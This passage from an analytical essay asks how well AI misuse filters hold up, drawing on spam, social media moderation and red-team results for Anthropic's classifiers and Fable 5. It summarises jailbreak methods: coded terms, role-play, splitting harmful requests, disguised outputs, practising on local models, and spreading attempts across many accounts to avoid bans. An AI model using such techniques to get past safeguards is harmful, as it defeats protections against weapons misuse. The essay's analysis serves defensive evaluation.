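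Over 26 days, the computers sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy adverts. Mail servers accepted about 83 million, or 24%. The rest failed, for example because the address was invalid or the server refused known spam senders. Fewer than one in 10,000 reached the inbox of the researchers' test accounts at the big webmail providers. The adverts brought 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy products worth about $2,732 in total.

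The pharmacy earned less than $8 per million messages, when spammers reportedly charged a little under $80 to send that many. A pharmacy that hired a spammer at that price would have paid about ten times what it earned. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the people running Storm were also behind the pharmacy adverts, since spamming could still be profitable for someone with their own network. They estimated that all of Storm could bring in around $3.5 million a year from pharmacy sales. A filter that blocks half of the messages still getting through would halve that income, while the spammer's costs would stay the same.

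The researchers could alter only a small part of one network's spam, and 28 purchases are too few to estimate a precise rate. Spam also remained common, making up about 47% of all email in 2024 according to an estimate by the security company Kaspersky. In the formula for remaining harm, email is close to the case where nearly everything reappears but the filter blocks almost all of it again.

Social media platforms can't copy all of this. Almost nobody wants spam, so recipients help email filters by reporting it. But the followers of an anti-vaccine influencer who writes in code want to read the posts and have no reason to report them. Social media filtering is therefore probably more like spam filtering when the target is scams and fake accounts than when it is material that people seek out.

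Meta's rules against covert influence campaigns target deceptive and coordinated behaviour, regardless of what the posts contain, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). But senders can fake their records too. Meta describes around 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that someone was probably storing until they were old enough to look trustworthy.

Meta concludes from these investigations that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." It mentions scam compounds that appeared in new countries after enforcement in Southeast Asia, and spyware companies that returned under new names. These are determined professionals, and anyone who gave up after one removal would be less likely to appear in such a report. Meta also says disruption raises these professionals' costs, and Storm's margins suggest this can matter a great deal.

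Removing fake accounts is best understood as a continuing effort, since Facebook's filter keeps catching them but has not eliminated them. In a report for the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts still made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth.

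### Low prevalence and successful evasion

In EvoHarmBench, software got about 80% of its rewritten posts past strong LLM moderators, yet platforms report that the prevalence of rule-breaking content is well below 1%. These results are compatible because the test includes only evaders, while most people who break a platform's rules probably aren't trying to evade anything. In 2025, Meta let users remove a first minor strike by completing a short course on the rules. Nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule they broke. Some may have been making excuses, and people with only one minor strike are not the worst offenders, but users who didn't know a rule are unlikely to have disguised their posts to get around it.

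In another invented example, users write 100,000 rule-breaking posts among 100 million, and every post gets the same number of views. The filter catches 80% of the plainly worded posts and 20% of the disguised ones. Without any filter, prevalence would be 0.1%.

| Share of rule-breaking posts in disguise | Posts the filter misses | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23,000 | 0.023% |
| 20% | 32,000 | 0.032% |
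| 50% | 50,000 | 0.050% |

When few people disguise their posts, the filter catches 77% of rule-breaking posts, even though disguised ones get past it four times out of five. As codes spread, the same software catches a smaller share, and prevalence more than doubles but stays very small. If the people labelling samples also miss half of the disguised posts, measured prevalence in the last row is 0.03% instead of 0.05%, which would hide much of the deterioration. Meta breaks its figures down by type of violation, not by whether the wording was disguised, so readers can't tell from its reports how many of the posts it missed were evading the filter.

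## How filters on AI systems have held up

Ordinary people mostly encounter AI filters in games, chatbots and image generators, where the filters work much like social media moderation. Operators have published few figures, so the evidence is mainly company statements and press reports, which describe how companies and users reacted but not how often users got past the filters. The evidence on filters against weapons-related misuse is much better, because developers pay people to attack them and publish the results.

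### Games and picture generators

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. In April 2021, its developer, Latitude, added a filter to stop sexual content involving children, after OpenAI, which supplied the model, asked it to act. Players complained that the filter also interrupted harmless stories, most famously over a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. They were at least as angry that Latitude's staff might read private stories the filter had flagged. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and within months former players launched NovelAI, a rival that ran on an open-weight model and promised encrypted, uncensored stories. Latitude later said it would stop punishing players over unpublished stories and would try to keep the AI from writing the banned material.

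Leaving seems to have mattered more here than rewording, and it was easy because people playing alone have no followers to lose. There are no public figures on how many players left, or on how many of them wanted the banned content rather than just privacy or a game that didn't interrupt them.

Midjourney, a service that generates images from written descriptions, at first used a list of banned words. In early 2023, the list included "placenta" and "fallopian tubes", and in March Midjourney added "arrested" after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread online. Such a list blocks medical illustrators as well as people seeking to cause harm, and users found other wordings that got through. David Holz, the company's founder, called the bans on anatomical terms temporary, and Midjourney later switched to software that judges the whole request. People who disliked the restrictions could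 already use Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model whose built-in filter they could switch off.

The filter on Microsoft Designer, a free picture generator, failed with worse consequences. In January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew tens of millions of views. The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer. The tool refused requests containing Swift's name, so members reworded theirs until they passed the filter. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but it tightened its checks on requests, and the known wordings reportedly stopped working.

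Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked the pictures to users of the message board 4chan who treated beating such filters as a game. Requiring extra effort will do little to discourage people who enjoy getting around filters.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, initially had few restrictions on images. Around the turn of 2026, users of X publicly asked it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, but other users could still use them in the separate Grok app. About a week later, the company announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone on X. Journalists who tested it afterwards still obtained some such pictures, especially outside X. Users had little need for coded language or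 another company's service because they could switch from X to the Grok app.

### Training a filter from written rules

The filters that developers have tested most heavily cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds them. Anthropic's staff start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for which kinds of content to allow and block. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

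A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests and answers for every category in the rules. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program invents new attacks. The developers add a large pool of harmless text so that the filter also learns what not to block. They then train two language models on all of this as classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) that Claude writes.

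This method avoids the shortage of training examples that social media platforms have faced. Facebook's classifiers missed the Christchurch video partly because they had been trained on so few like it, whereas Anthropic can generate as many examples as it needs from a rule. It can also rewrite the rule and retrain when somebody finds a gap. However, an attacker may think of something that the developers didn't anticipate and their software didn't generate.

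Anthropic tested a prototype in a competition that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues consider universal jailbreaks the most dangerous kind because a weapon takes many steps to make, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Real attackers would do better because they can retry, and a trick that works on one question often works on the next.

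The participants had to get answers to ten banned questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but that estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic cites the cautious figure of more than 3,000. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

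Many of the better results exploited the marking scheme. Some participants asked milder versions of the questions, and others got very long answers that earned marks through volume. One report looked like a complete success, but the researchers found that the filter had let text through because of a programming error, even though the classifier had correctly flagged it.

The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. That made it of little use as a product, and its resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of how a usable filter would perform. An improved version used more examples of permitted content, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. In a test using rules about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts against Claude from 86% to 4.4%.

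In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved version's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude alone, a difference of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A filter built with the same method from the prototype's broader rules refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the rate of false positives depends a good deal on how much a filter is supposed to cover.

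### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude with a filter for chemical weapons content, and set eight questions of increasing difficulty. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in over 300,000 chats. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic judged borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

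Some successful approaches replaced sensitive terms with innocent ones, as algospeak does. Others used codes, role-play or instructions intended to confuse the system.

Participants beat the filter within a week of public attack, but only roughly 1% of them succeeded, though they had come specifically to beat it. Anthropic points out that participants could check immediately whether an answer was good enough using an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, as EvoHarmBench did with its moderators, when it could have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrained on their attempts.

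That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the operator noticing the attack. The 339 participants were attacking a test system whose staff expected them. On a live service with millions of users, someone who needs only a few attempts may not stand out.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two weaknesses in the old system, in which one classifier checked only the request and another checked only the answer. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request.

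Such disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the second disguise removed most of the ability an attacker would want to use. Fillies and colleagues found a similar trade-off in coded posts, where the more heavily a post was disguised, the fewer readers understood it. But some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers will look for those.

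The first remedy was a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to beat but 50% more expensive to run. To save money, the researchers tried a two-stage design, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

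In the final version, the small classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the model computes internally while generating text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The theorem by Ball and colleagues doesn't cover the probe, because it concerns filters without access to the model's internals. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight.

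The researchers invited people to attack each design. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight banned questions.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused | Filter's computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
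| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of the classifiers uses roughly 1% as much computing as running the model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

The gain in robustness is less certain. The final version had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, while the old system's rate would have produced about 3.7. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, the old rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. This result also doesn't show that the final version is better than the two designs before it. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is less likely to be luck. The researchers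 also changed the questions and the payments partway through, which may have affected how hard people tried.

Anthropic says refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38%, however, came from an earlier version with different rules and thresholds. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the improvement about a third. At one refusal in 2,000, most users would rarely notice the filter, though people who work in chemistry or biology presumably encounter it more often.

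Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage design either, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for interpreting the headline result because it shows that paid volunteers can miss what specialists find. Anthropic also had some interest in a good score because it was testing its own filter, although it did publish the failures.

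### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, measures how long its own specialists take to defeat a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to defeat. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* as about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

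This is the best evidence that AI filters don't have to weaken over time. The testers were presumably getting better too, and the safeguards still improved faster. But the figure compares two models chosen from over 30 systems that the institute has studied, and the institute found a way past every system it tested. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that protection also varied between companies.

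Jailbreaking times also varied by subject. According to Davies, biological misuse took about 5 hours and other harmful content about 10 minutes, so developers have evidently concentrated on the dangers that worry them most. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that the improvements come from engineering effort a company chooses to make, which implies they could lapse if the company stopped.

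In 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This can't be compared directly with the seven hours of the earlier test, because the two tests covered different subjects and the attackers had about another year of experience and tools. In a separate test, the team used software to send thousands of prompts to a model that the newspaper doesn't name, until its safeguards failed. In February, the institute had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

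Automation makes hours a less useful measure of how well a filter holds up. Seven hours of specialist work is an obstacle for most people, and few have the skill to do it. If software can do the searching, an attacker needs only computing power and accounts that the developer hasn't yet banned.

The price of a jailbreak may be a better measure, and FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safety, has started to use it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. In July 2026, it seems to have mattered more which company's model was attacked than what any individual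 attacker did.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has probably had the most closely watched filters of any AI product. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. When a classifier fired, the system notified the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

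Passing a request down to a weaker model in this way is deliberate displacement. The blocked activity reappears in the formula for remaining harm, but at a lower severity, because the weaker model can do less with a dangerous request. People with innocent questions still get an answer, so each false positive does less damage.

Outsiders tested the safeguards before the launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a private competition with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks, and that one partner tried 30 publicly known techniques without success. Another partner, Trajectory Labs, applied the safeguards to Opus 4.8 and still got it to exploit a flaw in Firefox after five days, though Anthropic said this involved an earlier version of the filters. The UK institute developed a jailbreak for the version that went on sale. Anthropic maintained that none of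 these jailbreaks was universal. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model with a prompt shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the order was a response to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

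By Anthropic's account, the suspension did concern the filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

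Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his officials had worked with the company to analyse and approve the model.

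The repair took less than three weeks, which is fast compared with collecting and labelling thousands of new posts. But the 99% figure applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained the new classifier to stop, the same limit as in Lowd and Meek's results for retrained spam filters. Anthropic admits that the new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work, the change made Fable 5 less useful to programmers and did little to hinder attackers, who could use one of those models instead.

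Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's thresholds low, so that the filters would block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and argues that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got into the margin but never reached the dangerous core. The idea is sound, since an attacker has further to go when the boundary is well inside safe territory. But Anthropic decides where the core begins, and it has an interest in classifying a jailbreak as minor.

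The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a shared scale for grading jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The added capability matters most, and it is measured against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026 even if nobody had fixed it. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

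The safety margin was widest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about lab results and symptoms, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic then rewrote the rules with outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In August, it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were being passed to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

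This is good evidence that a filter built from written rules can become more precise within weeks. A looser filter would also have blocked fewer requests, though, and Anthropic published no figure for how many more harmful and ambiguous requests now get through. It says it checked that the classifier still generally reacts to them. The same problem arises with Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes this partly to the company now letting people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Some requests that counted as correctly blocked in June are therefore now allowed.

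## Where the comparison with social media holds and where it fails

People who have worked in platform moderation or computer security often think AI developers are repeating the history of those fields, but they disagree about how that history went. Some believe moderation slowly became useful, while others describe a contest that defenders kept losing.

### Lessons from platforms and computer security

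Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws five lessons from fifteen years of work in online safety and human rights, including time at TikTok. The lesson most relevant to filters is that adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well than designing it in. She also notes that companies began sharing fingerprints of terrorist videos only after years of Islamic State content. This is a good argument for early cooperation, but it isn't evidence on whether filters last. Vykhrest accepts that AI is fundamentally different from social media, because advanced systems generate content, make decisions and act, while social media mostly amplified what users posted.

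Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, are more positive about moderation. They write that it had always seemed "a feeble brake" but gradually proved able to slow dangers while leaving room for open debate. They want AI companies to write fuller rules, since Meta's published policy for its AI was just over three pages long, compared with about 80 pages for its social media rules. But a developer may train its filters on much longer rules than it publishes, so a short public policy doesn't prove that the rules are thin. Carozza and Nossel give no figures for the improvement in moderation, and both sit on the Oversight Board, so they have some stake in the idea that moderation works.

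Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* comes closer to the claim that filters wear out. Its author, who worked on AI safety at Meta, writes that classifiers for words and images were easy to fool, expensive to maintain and "perpetually behind". Moderators got better results by looking at behaviour. For example, a misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and mainly measure how quickly, and in what pattern, people reshared it. But the author mentions in passing that large language models have since made it practical to classify content, so some of the earlier weakness may have been due to the tools available then.

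The most pessimistic comparison is with computer security. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) examines the extra training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and describes a cycle in which an attacker finds a jailbreak, the developer patches that particular method, and the attacker finds another. New jailbreaks take so little effort that bloggers maintain lists of them, while defences take a lot of work and often fail against other kinds of attack. For 22 months, one short phrase could override the instructions that developers gave to OpenAI's models. The researchers predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences.

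Their strongest precedent is memory safety. In programs written in languages such as C, a bug can let an attacker overwrite parts of the computer's memory and take control. Decades of defences have not ended these attacks, and such bugs still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting solutions were to prove mathematically that a program has no such bugs, or to switch to a language that prevents them, such as Rust.

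AI filters have no obvious equivalent to switching programming languages, which works because programmers can state exactly what a program must never do, such as write past the end of a list. Nobody can define a harmful request that precisely. The researchers recommend separating the developer's instructions from the user's text, which would help when a user tries to override those instructions. It would help less when a user simply asks for something harmful, because the model is meant to answer users.

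The prediction has held up only partly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still gets past every system it tests, but some take far more time. Williams-King and colleagues themselves write that a defender can't stay ahead while attacks need far fewer resources than defences, and must therefore change that balance. Some developers have made progress by this standard, though it may owe more to separate classifiers than to the safety training that the researchers criticise.

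In the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), the speakers are less sure that the comparison helps. Iyer, who used to work on moderation at Meta, says that even moderators don't think hiring more of them would solve the problem. A company can reduce whatever it has defined, such as hate speech, but people will stir up hatred in ways the definition doesn't cover, such as by publicising real crimes committed by members of one group. Sullivan, who heads an industry partnership on online safety, places AI companions and chatbots somewhere between social media and search engines. Frazier, a legal scholar, doubts that it makes sense to repeat the fights over misinformation with AI.

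These doubts mainly concern companion chatbots, where the worry is emotional dependence. They don't carry over directly to filters against weapons-related misuse, where developers have a narrower target. The comparison therefore needs testing one feature at a time.

### A message with only one reader

When a coded term on social media becomes popular enough to reach an audience, moderators can notice it too. Only the model has to understand a request to an AI system, so a user can invent a disguise, use it once and tell nobody. The developer's staff then have no hashtag or slang term to look up.

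A person who gets a disguised request past the filter may still receive a poor answer. In Anthropic's tests, some disguises made Claude much worse at answering science questions. This effect could shrink as models get better at understanding unusual text. Developers can build filters from better models too, but only from ones cheap enough to check every message.

People who can't invent a jailbreak themselves still depend on published ones, which developers can also read. Unlike a private jailbreak, a popular one therefore has much the same weakness as a popular algospeak term.

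AI operators also get no user reports from private chats, because only the person who made the request sees the conversation. According to the Forum AI author, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic look for suspicious patterns across accounts but have no equivalent of watching how a post spreads. If behaviour was a more reliable signal than content on social media, AI filters have to rely more on content.

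AI developers can check a message before it does any harm, which *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) lists as one difference between AI and social media. The difference is smaller than it looks, since TikTok also checks videos before they go live. A platform that removes a post after an hour can't undo the views it already had, just as an AI system can't take back a dangerous answer.

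### When a single success matters

On social media, harm mostly grows with the number of views, so platforms treat a low prevalence of harmful content as a success. Carozza and Nossel's image of a brake fits this kind of harm, because slowing it is worthwhile even if nobody can stop it.

Blocking 99% of attempts would nearly solve a spam problem, but it would still leave an alarming risk if the attempts were to get help making a weapon. Suppose ten groups want such help, and a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The filter reduces the expected number of successes from ten to 0.1, but if the outcomes are independent, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one group gets through.

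Someone who gets the help may still be unable to make the weapon. A biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. So the chance of an attack is lower than the 10%, though nobody can say by how much.

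The record of social media is a reasonable guide for most of what AI filters block, such as insults, scams and fake pictures of celebrities, where the main concern is how much gets through. It is a poor guide for the few subjects where getting past the filter once could be a catastrophe.

### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

An AI provider receives every request and can close the accounts of people who keep triggering the filter. How much this helps depends on how easily they can get new accounts. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. With 50 accounts, the attacker can again make 1,000 attempts, and the chance returns to 63%.

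| Chance per attempt | Attempts per account | Accounts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 50 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 50 | 9.5% |

In the fourth row, the provider notices after five accounts that they belong to the same person, perhaps because they share a payment card. In the last row, the provider never links the accounts, but its filter is ten times better. Both rows give the same result, so an operator can gain as much from identifying people as from improving the filter.

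Threatening to close accounts is less effective for AI providers than for social media platforms in one respect. A creator who loses a TikTok account loses its followers, while a new chatbot account is as good as the old one. Meta's figures on fake accounts suggest that determined people can create huge numbers of accounts when accounts are free. To discourage this, AI providers can require payment or proof of identity, or give new users less access at first. Iyer recommends the last approach for social media, where a platform can limit how many strangers a new account may contact.

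Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the filter or the person trying to get past it. If a method either always works or never does, repeating it 1,000 times is no better than trying it once. But a person who learns from each refusal will do better than the figures in the table, as the rewriting software in EvoHarmBench did.

The provider may also see only part of an attacker's work. Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on a wide range of models, so someone could practise on a model running on their own computer and try the protected service only at the end. Becker and colleagues similarly tested altered posts on copies of the filters. An attacker who arrives with a method that works 5% of the time needs only 14 attempts for an even chance of success, which is under the limit of 20.

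Strict limits also affect innocent users. If the provider closes accounts after 20 blocked requests, someone with 0.05% of their requests wrongly blocked will reach the limit after about 40,000 requests, which few people send. A virologist with 5% of requests wrongly blocked will reach it after about 400. A provider that wants to keep scientists as customers needs to have a person review such accounts before closing them and to let their owners appeal.

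### The burden on legitimate users

The comparison holds best for users' complaints about moderation. The University of Chicago describes a study of more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools. Users generally said the tools blocked obvious abuse effectively, but fiction writers complained that filters stopped violence in historical and fantasy stories. Few of the companies' policies explained exactly how to report a problem or appeal. People who post on Reddit about a filter are probably more annoyed than most, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

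A filter blocks these stories for the same reason that social media filters remove sex education. It can't measure harm directly, so it relies on signs of harm, such as violent words. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Public facing censorship is safety theater* illustrates this problem with TikTok. Developers can reduce the errors, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter, but *AI safety is not a model property*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes a more basic objection. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of never helping one.

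The objection correctly implies that a filter can't both guarantee against misuse and have a very low error rate in biology. But a filter can be worthwhile without that guarantee, because blocking the few questions that have hardly any innocent use would still slow an attacker down.

AI companies may have more reason than platforms to block too much. Carozza and Nossel explain that American law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, but that most legal experts don't expect the same protection for what a chatbot writes. A company that could lose a lawsuit over one bad answer will probably accept many unnecessary refusals to avoid that risk.

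A platform mostly chooses between leaving a post up, showing it to fewer people and removing it, while an AI system can write a different answer. It can explain how a disease spreads and leave out how to grow the organism that causes it. The Forum AI author considers this the main improvement over social media, because a company can ask what a good answer would contain instead of only whether to allow one. This could make each mistake less harmful to the user, but also harder to notice, since someone who gets a slightly vague answer may not realise that the company's rules shaped it.

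### Moving to open-weight models

People blocked by an AI system's filter can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. They don't lose an audience by switching, as they might on social media, so their choice depends mainly on how much worse the open-weight model is.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at about three months (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

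The lag is a little longer for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, AISI reports that on short tasks, the strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
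|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject. The estimates disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and the tests differ too much to settle it. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of seven or eight months. The newsletter Interconnects considers such indices incomplete because they test models without the software the models are trained to work with. The gap is probably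 between a few months and most of a year. These figures don't apply directly to biology, and AISI warns against extending its results to other subjects.

Suppose a closed model released in January can do something dangerous, and its filter stops all misuse. If open-weight models trail by four months, one of them can do the same thing in May, so the filter has delayed misuse by four months. If a better closed model follows in March, its filter prevents misuse of the new abilities until July. Filters can therefore always block misuse of the newest abilities, but only for a few months each.

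Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". She argues that once somebody has reached a given level of AI ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so trying to withhold it for good requires ever more intrusive controls and still fails. The delay is useful if people spend it preparing. She suggests helping power grid operators improve their security, building better disease detection systems, and stockpiling protective equipment. She also warns that very fast progress could leave too little time to prepare, and that her argument doesn't cover the risk of losing control of AI systems.

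How much four months helps depends on the defence. A software company can fix a known vulnerability in that time, but a new vaccine or a nationwide upgrade of hospital computers will normally take longer. Even software defenders may have to move faster than they do now. In a report that Epoch AI dates to October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. A filter on a closed model can't prevent this, so Firefox's makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

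For ordinary people, the delay may be longer than four months. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a hosting company, which adds friction, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within a year or less. The price per task probably won't deter people, though. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Safeguards weren't much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking a few more times.

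In the formula for remaining harm, d is high for open-weight models because most determined people could switch to one, and s is below 1. If an attacker needs to be ahead of the defenders, a model that is four months old may be much less useful, so s could be low. If the target is a school that hasn't updated its computers for two years, the older model will do almost as well, so s is close to 1.

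### Whether to defend the model or everything else

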